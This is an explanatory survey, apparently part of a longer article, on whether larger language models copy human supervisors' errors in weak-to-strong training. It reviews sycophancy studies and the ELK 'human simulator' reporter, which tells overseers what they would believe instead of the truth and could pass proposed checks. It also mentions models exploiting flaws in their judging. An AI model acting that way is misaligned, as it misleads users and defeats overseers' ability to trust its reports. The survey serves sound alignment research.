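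The trend is less clear in a later test. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models eight flipped examples. Averaging the results for Gemma 3 over five two-choice tasks gives these figures:

| Gemma 3 model | Wrong answers after correct examples | Wrong answers after flipped examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25.7% | 46.6% | 21.0 points |
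| 4 billion | 19.1% | 29.2% | 10.1 points |
| 12 billion | 15.5% | 40.3% | 24.8 points |

The last column works like excess error agreement, since it subtracts the errors each model makes anyway. It is highest for the largest model but lowest for the middle one. The models are all instruction-tuned, and eight examples may be too few to show a trend.

On film reviews, the original Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped labels 62.6% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 52.6%. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels at all, but the measure behind that conclusion counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn some flipped tasks. The ability may therefore appear at much smaller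 sizes than the Google results suggested.

Models of any size will copy if the pattern is simple enough. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, then asked about items for which that label was wrong. Every model's accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had mixed labels. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, lost the most accuracy, but only because it had been the most accurate with mixed labels.

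Liu also looked inside a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The right answer could almost always be read from its middle layers, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. As in OpenAI's test with the weak label written into the prompt, the models only had to repeat a label from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would predict someone's errors.

### Common misconceptions

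In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found that larger models were more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Smaller versions gave answers that were less informative but closer to the truth.

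In another model family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Small models had an advantage in this test because it counted evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful. But the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where evasion was impossible. In that version, the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one.

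The choice of questions might also have exaggerated the trend, because for about half of the set, Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J, which they didn't use for this filtering, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the problem was specific to misconceptions.

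These models were not finetuned on human labels, but they were pretrained to predict human writing, in which a popular falsehood can be the most likely continuation. In that sense, they were trained to imitate people on far more data than OpenAI's students got from their supervisors, and the larger models imitated people's mistakes more closely. We would expect this if OpenAI's students copied few errors mainly because they had few labels.

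The results are old, and developers now train models to answer questions accurately. Even in 2021, a prompt that encouraged truthful answers made the largest GPT-3 model more truthful. With that prompt it scored 58%, the best of any model, while a person who could look up the answers scored 94%. The improvement suggests that the model had learned some of the right answers but didn't give them by default.

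### Repeating a user's opinion

Early studies also found that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whatever view the user expressed. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported this in 2022 for Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, ran the same tests on PaLM. The tests described a user with a particular view, then asked the model for its opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter models, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion.

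One reason, Wei and colleagues suggest, is that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's view. These questions also have no correct answer, so a larger model's extra knowledge gives it little basis for disagreeing with the user.

In a second test, Flan-PaLM models of every size tended to accept obviously false sums when the user agreed with them, even though almost all the models rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion. Brief additional finetuning on examples where the user's opinion had no connection with the truth fixed this for the larger models. The smallest model instead began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

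Tests of newer models on factual questions mostly show the opposite trend with size. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open-weight models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions to which a model knew the answer, then added a statement supporting a wrong answer. Models changed their answer 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert.

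The team measured how strongly a model prefers the truth by its margin,

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and how far the added statement reduces that margin. The model gives in when the reduction is bigger than the original margin. If a statement reduces the margin by 4, a model that starts at 3 will change its answer and one that starts at 6 will not. The table shows the median changes from the smallest to the largest model in a family:

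| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the original margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Change in resistance to the statement | −0.85 | +1.44 |

Larger base models preferred the truth more strongly, but the wrong suggestion also moved them slightly further. The first effect was bigger, so the larger model still had the higher margin in favor of the truth after the suggestion in 81% of comparisons. However, base models showed no clear trend with size in how often they adopted the wrong suggestion. Larger instruction-tuned models adopted it less often than smaller ones, whether their original preference for the truth was weak or strong.

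*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) likewise reports that larger models held their position longer when a user kept disagreeing. But De Marez and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one in which larger Llama 2 chat models were easier to mislead and one that found no clear relationship with size.

So the early finding that larger models echo people more doesn't hold for every kind of question or training. In most of these tests, the user also states their opinion or makes it easy to guess. A student that learns from human labels would have to work out what a person would think of each new question.

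### Predicting how people will answer

The most direct evidence that larger models know more about people comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and general-knowledge questions, and tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The models had to predict what share of a group would choose each option. Their score for a question is essentially

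100 × (1 − distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers)

where distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B. An even split is 0.30 away from the human answers. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is 0.10 away, so it scores about 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does worse than an even split gets a negative score. The real benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

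Scores generally rose with size. The Qwen2.5 family has the most complete set of sizes:

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −3.0 | Not tested |
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, but all the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so this is a poor estimate of what current models could score. Larger models generally scored higher, with exceptions such as the base versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 4.1 with 8 billion parameters and 1.2 with 70 billion. Across eight models, scores for predicting people had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

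Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were better at predicting how people answer than at answering like them. They tested two ways of getting predictions. In one, the model stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. In the other, it answered the question as a member of the group, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave to the options. The stated percentages were much more accurate for every model they compared, and the answer probabilities often scored far below zero.

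Some of that gap comes from overconfidence. If people split 60% to 40% and a model puts all its probability on the more popular answer, its distance from the human answers is 0.40. Splitting its probability evenly would put it only 0.10 away, so the model scores −300 even though it picked the most common answer. A low score doesn't always mean that a model misjudged what most people think. But it does show that one can't infer how a model will answer from how well the model describes other people's answers.

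The benchmark also provides only limited evidence about copying errors, because most of its questions ask about opinions, personality or choices, which have no correct answer for a student to give instead.

### Acting as a weaker learner

Capable models often do badly when researchers ask them to make the mistakes a particular student would make. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares the accuracy of real students with that of simulated ones, after dividing the students into thirds by ability:

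| Dataset | Real students (low / middle / high) | Model told to act as the student | Model of learner behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| XES3G5M | 74% / 85% / 93% | 50% / 50% / 50% | 74% / 84% / 92% |
| Eedi | 34% / 58% / 81% | 59% / 59% / 59% | 42% / 61% / 75% |
| ENEM | 22% / 39% / 61% | 83% / 83% / 83% | 15% / 39% / 68% |

Simple role-play gave the same accuracy for weak and strong students. In the ENEM data, it made the weakest third look almost four times as accurate as they were. The system designed to model learners came much closer, so the students' answers must have been at least partly predictable.

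Matching a student's accuracy is easier than matching the student's mistakes. In a separate test on dialogues, the same system reproduced 31.5% of real errors in one dataset and 56.5% in another, counting only errors that matched on all three features the researchers had labelled. These rates were 1.8 and 5.1 times those of the best alternative, but the system still missed many errors.

Training on examples of mistakes also helps models reproduce them. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) constructed wrong answers and the misconceptions that might lead to them. Models trained on these examples got better at giving the wrong answer that a student with a particular misconception would give. A model's failure at role-play is therefore weak evidence that it would resist learning people's errors in finetuning.

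Models may be unable to copy some mistakes even with training. *Embracing Imperfection* (2025) reports that every method it compares had difficulty predicting careless slips, such as typing errors in a student's program. A student model could average out errors like these in its training labels, as OpenAI's student models did with random errors. It is more likely to copy misconceptions, because many people share them and they affect similar questions in similar ways.

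### Reading times

Larger models are less like people in at least one respect. Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists compare reading times with a model's surprisal. The surprisal of a word is −log of the probability the model gave it. In base 2, a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* says earlier studies consistently found that models that were better at predicting text also fitted reading times better, but it reports a worse fit for larger models. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, then varied model size and training data separately. Most models of the sizes now in use fitted reading times best after about two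 billion tokens of training, and worse after that. The amount of training data seemed to be the main cause of the poorer fit.

A likely reason is that these models have read far more than any person, so they can predict words that surprise people. This supports the idea that extra pretraining moves a model's own judgements away from those of a less knowledgeable supervisor. But nobody had prompted or finetuned these models to predict reading times. A large model that finds a word easy to predict might still be able to identify it as one most readers would not expect.

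### Finetuning on human choices

Training a model on people's own answers comes closest to the OpenAI setup. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3.1 70B. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the training data came from 160 psychology experiments written in ordinary language. The resulting model predicted participants' choices in such experiments well.

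Hu and colleagues included Centaur in their benchmark, along with Minitaur, an eight-billion-parameter counterpart. Most of the benchmark's questions are quite unlike the training experiments, so the scores show how well the imitation carried over:

| Parameters | Original Llama 3.1 | After finetuning on human choices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.1 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

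Finetuning made both models more like people on new questions, and the smaller one improved more. This matches the direction of OpenAI's trend, even though larger models usually did better on this benchmark. But this is only one pair of models, and the larger one started with an unusually low score. Hu and colleagues also ran the 70-billion-parameter models in a more compressed form, which may have lowered their scores by a few points.

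The comparison doesn't measure error agreement either, because a model can score well by matching people's opinions and choices without repeating their factual mistakes. To test for OpenAI's trend, researchers would have to finetune models of several sizes on human answers to questions with known solutions, then measure each model's excess error agreement with those people on new questions.

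## Whether the trend would hold when people are the supervisors

Larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors, but their pretraining had taught them to predict text written by people and had given them no practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues see this as one of two main weaknesses in their analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily fit human labels by imitating people. A model that did this would give human-level answers even when it was capable of better ones.

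"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls this problem imitation saliency. Something is salient to a model if the model represents it prominently enough for finetuning to pick it up easily. Human judgement may be salient to a large language model in a way that a much smaller network's answers are not. The trend with size is part of the reason for concern, because if small models are harder for larger students to imitate, the experiments may make weak supervision look better than it would be with people.

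The other weakness is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers. A superhuman model might instead get its best knowledge from reinforcement learning. People may never have written that knowledge down, so it could be harder to bring out with finetuning. The experiment with AlexNet as supervisor is somewhat reassuring, because students pretrained on unlabeled images still outperformed it. But with people as supervisors, the errors could be easier to learn, and the right answers could also be harder to bring out.

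### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raised this worry before the experiments were run. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts people would rate as good. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast still looks fine. But the predictor has to take the picture into account to forecast correctly what the camera will show, so in some sense the system contains knowledge of the theft.

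To access this knowledge, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions about the vault. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases.

| Reporter | How it answers | "Is the diamond still there?" after an undetectable theft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it in human terms | No |
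| Human simulator | Works out what a person would believe after watching the video | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters have the same loss, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. Weak-to-strong training is in the second situation because the weak model always mislabels some cases.

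A simulator may be harder to learn than a translator because it needs a model of what people know and how they reason, while a translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's internal workings. A simulator may also need more computation, since it has to reason through the evidence as a person would and can't just reuse what the predictor has already worked out, as a translator can.

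Christiano and colleagues argue that these advantages may not last as models grow. A simulator's complexity depends on people, who stay the same, but a translator's complexity depends on how far the model's concepts are from ours. If a model represents the world as solid objects, reading off how many people are in a room is fairly simple. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the translation is much longer.

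As an invented example, suppose a simulator has a complexity of 100 units in a model of any size, while a translator has a complexity of 20 in a small model, 60 in a larger one and 150 in a very large one. Training that favours simple solutions could then produce an honest translator in the first two models and a simulator in the third, and the first two models' answers would give no sign of the change.

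A language model may be able to simulate people much earlier than this, because it learns much of how to model them in pretraining. The argument about complexity includes the difficulty of that learning, but finetuning would only have to connect the existing ability to the model's answers.

A preference for quick answers doesn't reliably help either. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers as early as possible could therefore report what people will believe rather than what will happen.

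The Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, later offered prizes for training methods that would favour honest reporters. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The same report gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same on camera. But a simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find believable.

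All of this is worst-case reasoning. The researchers reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, without estimating how common such cases are. So the argument shows how large models could start to copy people, but not whether or when they would.

### Telling human error apart from truth

A model that can predict people's mistakes doesn't have to repeat them, because it might represent what people tend to say separately from what is true. A model that represents a misconception accurately may also be better at avoiding it than one that represents it only vaguely.

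*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers finetuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to solve problems as a learner with a particular misconception would. As this "novice student" model acquired the misconception, it got worse at solving problems, including types of problem to which the misconception didn't apply. The researchers also trained an "expert tutor" model on both misconceptions and correct solutions, and it still reproduced the misconceptions where they applied.

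So training on both kinds of example seems to let a model tell them apart. A student trained only on human labels is closer to the novice, because nothing in its data marks which labels are wrong. It may still represent the right answers internally, as the models with planted errors did, but its outputs might not reflect them.

A method may also fail to select the truth, even when the model represents it. In the blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues asked a model to judge whether political claims were true. Most of their label-free methods picked up each claim's political leaning instead, although the prompt clearly stated the task. On a set of online comments, the methods tended to pick up toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else. None of these tests involved weak-to-strong finetuning, but they suggest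 that methods can pick up a prominent human trait instead of the concept researchers want.

One forum commenter on the OpenAI results proposed using only labels that people can get right. Developers would finetune a model to follow instructions on many tasks that people can check, then instruct it to do the harder task well. The commenter thought a model would be more likely to learn "follow the instruction" than "follow the instruction unless the task is beyond human ability". Christiano and colleagues' counterexample applies here too, because a model that always gives the answer people would approve of could do equally well on the tasks people can check.

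The same commenter pointed out that people would choose more or less at random between two actions they didn't understand at all. A student should be able to average out such errors, as OpenAI's students did with random errors, but labels that are pure guesses contain no information about the task. The dangerous cases are more likely to be those where people hold firm opinions that are consistently wrong.

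The strongest empirical reason for optimism is that larger students kept getting more accurate on OpenAI's language tasks under the same supervisor, even though the supervisor's errors seem to have been partly predictable. In the forum argument over these results, one participant took this as evidence that learning the labellers' mistakes is not an obviously fatal problem. The results support that view for small-model supervisors on familiar tasks. But chess accuracy hardly improved with the weakest supervisors, and the argument about imitation saliency concerns a kind of error that none of these students encountered.

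### Experiments with human labels

A direct test would finetune large models on labels from people who know less than the models do. Burns and colleagues suggest using third graders, aged about eight or nine, as the labelers and checking whether the results resemble those with small models. Few published experiments like this have turned up, and none was designed to measure how error agreement changes with student size. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that its methods still need adapting to human labels, with their differences in bias and expertise.

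The closest test is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which gave Llama models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. Language models are much better at this than people. Five annotators labelled 48 pairs for use in prompts and another 100 to measure human accuracy.

| Source of labels or answers | Accuracy |
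|---|---|
| Annotators, on the 48 training pairs | 53.8% |
| Annotators, on the 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Model using correct labels | 80.5% |
| Model using labels it generated itself | 79.7% |

When prompted with the human labels, the model did much worse than it could with correct labels, but this doesn't show that it copied human errors. At 53.8% accuracy, only about 26 of the 48 labels were right, and guessing would get 24 right on average. The labels therefore provided very little information about the task, whether or not their errors followed a pattern. A student model might do poorly because it couldn't infer the task from them.

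The method for generating the model's own labels searches for a set that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Wen and colleagues also compared these self-generated labels with human labels for judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 65.5% accuracy with human labels and 68.0% with its own.

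Here the team used the majority view of four people as the correct answer, so copying one annotator's slips would lower a model's measured accuracy, while copying a bias shared by most people would raise it. The test can show that individual human labels are noisy, but not whether the model learned mistakes that people have in common.

A third test used Claude 4 Sonnet. The team trained one reward model on Claude's own labels for 5,000 comparisons and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels for those subjects were more reliable. Another Claude reward model scored both assistants, so this test also can't show whether either had picked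 up errors that people share.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, finetuned Flan-T5 students with 80, 250 and 780 million parameters on labels from real crowdworkers to classify comments, film reviews and emotions. On one dataset, where workers decided whether a comment was a personal attack, individual workers' agreement with the reference answers ranged from 9% to 100%. For each dataset, the team combined the workers who agreed most and least with the reference answers.

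Their method, REALM, estimates a reliability β for each worker while it trains the model. It treats the worker's label as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess:

P(label) = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

where K is the number of options. Suppose the model puts 5% on the label that a worker has chosen from two options. Ordinary training gives a loss of about 3.0, which pushes the model hard towards the worker's answer. If REALM has estimated the worker's reliability at 0.1, the loss is only about 0.79 and there is much less pressure to change.

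REALM was the most accurate method on all three datasets with very uneven workers, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. So ordinary finetuning absorbed some of the workers' errors. In separate tests with simulated annotators, REALM's advantage over ordinary finetuning grew with model size. Larger students may have lost more accuracy to bad labels, which would fit a rising excess error agreement, or they may have made better use of good labels. All of these models are also very small by current standards, and most people are competent at reading film reviews.

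Ghiasvand and colleagues can detect unreliable workers because the workers disagree with each other or with the patterns the model finds. Errors that everyone shares are harder to detect because, as Li and Cai point out, adding some amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. If every reviewer scores confident-sounding answers one point too high, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Neither averaging more reviewers' scores nor studying their disagreements can distinguish the two cases.

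A language model can also likely represent errors that many people share better than other errors, because the shared ones appear so often in its pretraining data. A large model might therefore filter out individual slips very well but keep common misconceptions.

### Learning speeds and early stopping

Even if large models can learn people's errors, stopping training early might prevent the damage. A commenter in the forum argument over the OpenAI results thought that with early stopping and a fixed supervisor, accuracy usually would not fall as students got larger. The commenter's other conditions were that people judge the steps a model takes as well as the results, and that the model not be trying to do badly. But accuracy would probably plateau, because larger students would need to stop training earlier and earlier.

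A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of two-choice questions, and the student learns the task *r* times as fast as it learns the supervisor's errors. At time *t*, its accuracy is

(1 − 0.5e^(−*rt*)) × (0.6 + 0.4e^(−*t*))

The first part is the student's grasp of the task, which rises from 50% (guessing) to 100%. The second is the share of questions on which it hasn't learned to copy an error, which falls from 100% to 60%. If training continues long enough, accuracy always ends at 60%. The table shows the results of stopping training at the best moment.

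| Speed of learning the task, compared with the errors | Best accuracy | Error agreement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 60% | 100% |
| Equally fast | 61% | 78% |
| 3 times as fast | 75% | 50% |
| 10 times as fast | 87% | 26% |

The best accuracy depends only on the ratio between how fast a model learns the task and how fast it learns the errors. If a larger model learns both twice as fast, it has to stop training in half the time and does no better than the smaller one, so accuracy plateaus. Accuracy keeps rising with size only if larger models speed up more on the task than on the errors. If they speed up more on the errors, accuracy falls even when training stops at the best point, a possibility the commenter also acknowledged.

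We don't know these speeds for human errors. In the misconception experiments, the model needed 2,000 correct examples per type of problem to reach 90% accuracy, but it learned many misconceptions from far fewer. This looks discouraging, though a misconception may be only a small change to a method the model has already learned. Other misconceptions took considerably more examples, so the ratio probably varies a lot across human errors.

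The calculation also assumes that someone knows when to stop training. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise conclude from their theory that fitting weak labels too thoroughly can undermine the student. But when people can't judge the task, they have no correct labels for choosing the best stopping point. The forum commenter suggested finding it on similar tasks that have reliable labels and extrapolating from smaller models. This would work only if people's errors are about as easy to learn on those tasks as on the ones people can't judge.

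The commenter thought that judging a model only by its results could cause worse problems. The model might learn to exploit flaws in the judging, so that it seems to keep improving when it isn't. To test this, the commenter proposed pretraining models of several sizes on video games with exploitable flaws, then finetuning them on a new game that also has flaws. If exploiting the flaws gives more reward than playing properly, larger models might play worse no matter how early training stops.

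### Three possible curves

With people as supervisors, error agreement could keep falling as students grow, level off, or start to rise again.

Error copying would keep falling as models grow if most human errors are unpredictable from the question, or if extra pretraining improves a model's knowledge of the task more than its ability to predict people's mistakes. In the Bayesian calculation, the prior odds favoring the truth over copying would then grow with model size. Researchers could test this by training students of several sizes on the same human labels and recording how many labels each is trained on before its accuracy starts to drop. A later drop in larger students would support this forecast.

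Error agreement would level off if students can predict some human errors and not others. For example, suppose 70% of the annotators' mistakes on two-choice questions come from common misconceptions and 30% are individual slips. A student that copies all the misconceptions and corrects all the slips would have an error agreement of 70%, and making it larger would not lower that figure. Researchers could test for this by having several people label each question. Larger students would copy fewer of the mistakes made by a single annotator, but they would still copy those made by most annotators just as often.

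The third possibility resembles the U-shaped curves from the inverse scaling contest. On those tasks, the upturn meant that the largest models performed better, but here it would mean that the largest students had become better at copying mistakes. The human simulator argument implies such an upturn if, beyond some size, simulating people becomes easier than answering honestly.

The difficulty a student network has in copying another network might also disappear when people are the supervisors, because it seems to depend on how far the student starts from its teacher. A person has no weights for the student to start near, but a model that has read a great deal of human writing may start with judgements much closer to people's than to a small network's.

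Another forum commenter suggested that a student that gets better at learning its teacher's mistakes would do worse at first, but might improve again once it could work out which mistakes the teacher would want it to correct. To improve again, the student would have to treat the labels as evidence of what people want, which ordinary finetuning doesn't reward.

Raw error agreement would be slow to reveal an upward turn, because larger models also make fewer mistakes of their own. Excess error agreement, which subtracts the errors the strong ceiling shares with the supervisor, could reveal it earlier. The figures in this table are invented.

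| Student size | Ceiling's error agreement | Excess error agreement | Student's error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 5 points | 75% |
| Medium | 50% | 15 points | 65% |
| Large | 35% | 25 points | 60% |
| Very large | 25% | 40 points | 65% |

Error agreement falls across the first three sizes and rises only at the fourth, while the excess rises from the start. A rising excess doesn't guarantee that agreement will later rise, since the ceiling's errors might continue to fall faster, but a flat or falling excess would make a later rise much less likely.

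The accuracy results from OpenAI's language tasks suggest that the excess was already rising with small-model supervisors. To test whether it would rise faster with people, researchers could collect answers from novices, such as the third-graders that Burns and colleagues propose, on questions with known answers. They would then finetune several sizes of student from one model family on three sets of labels with the same accuracy: the novices' answers, a small model's answers, and correct answers with random errors added. If the excess grew fastest with the novices' labels, imitation saliency would be a real effect, and its size would show how misleading the results with small-model supervisors could be. If it grew no faster than with the small model's labels, the analogy would be much better supported, at least for tasks that novices can attempt.
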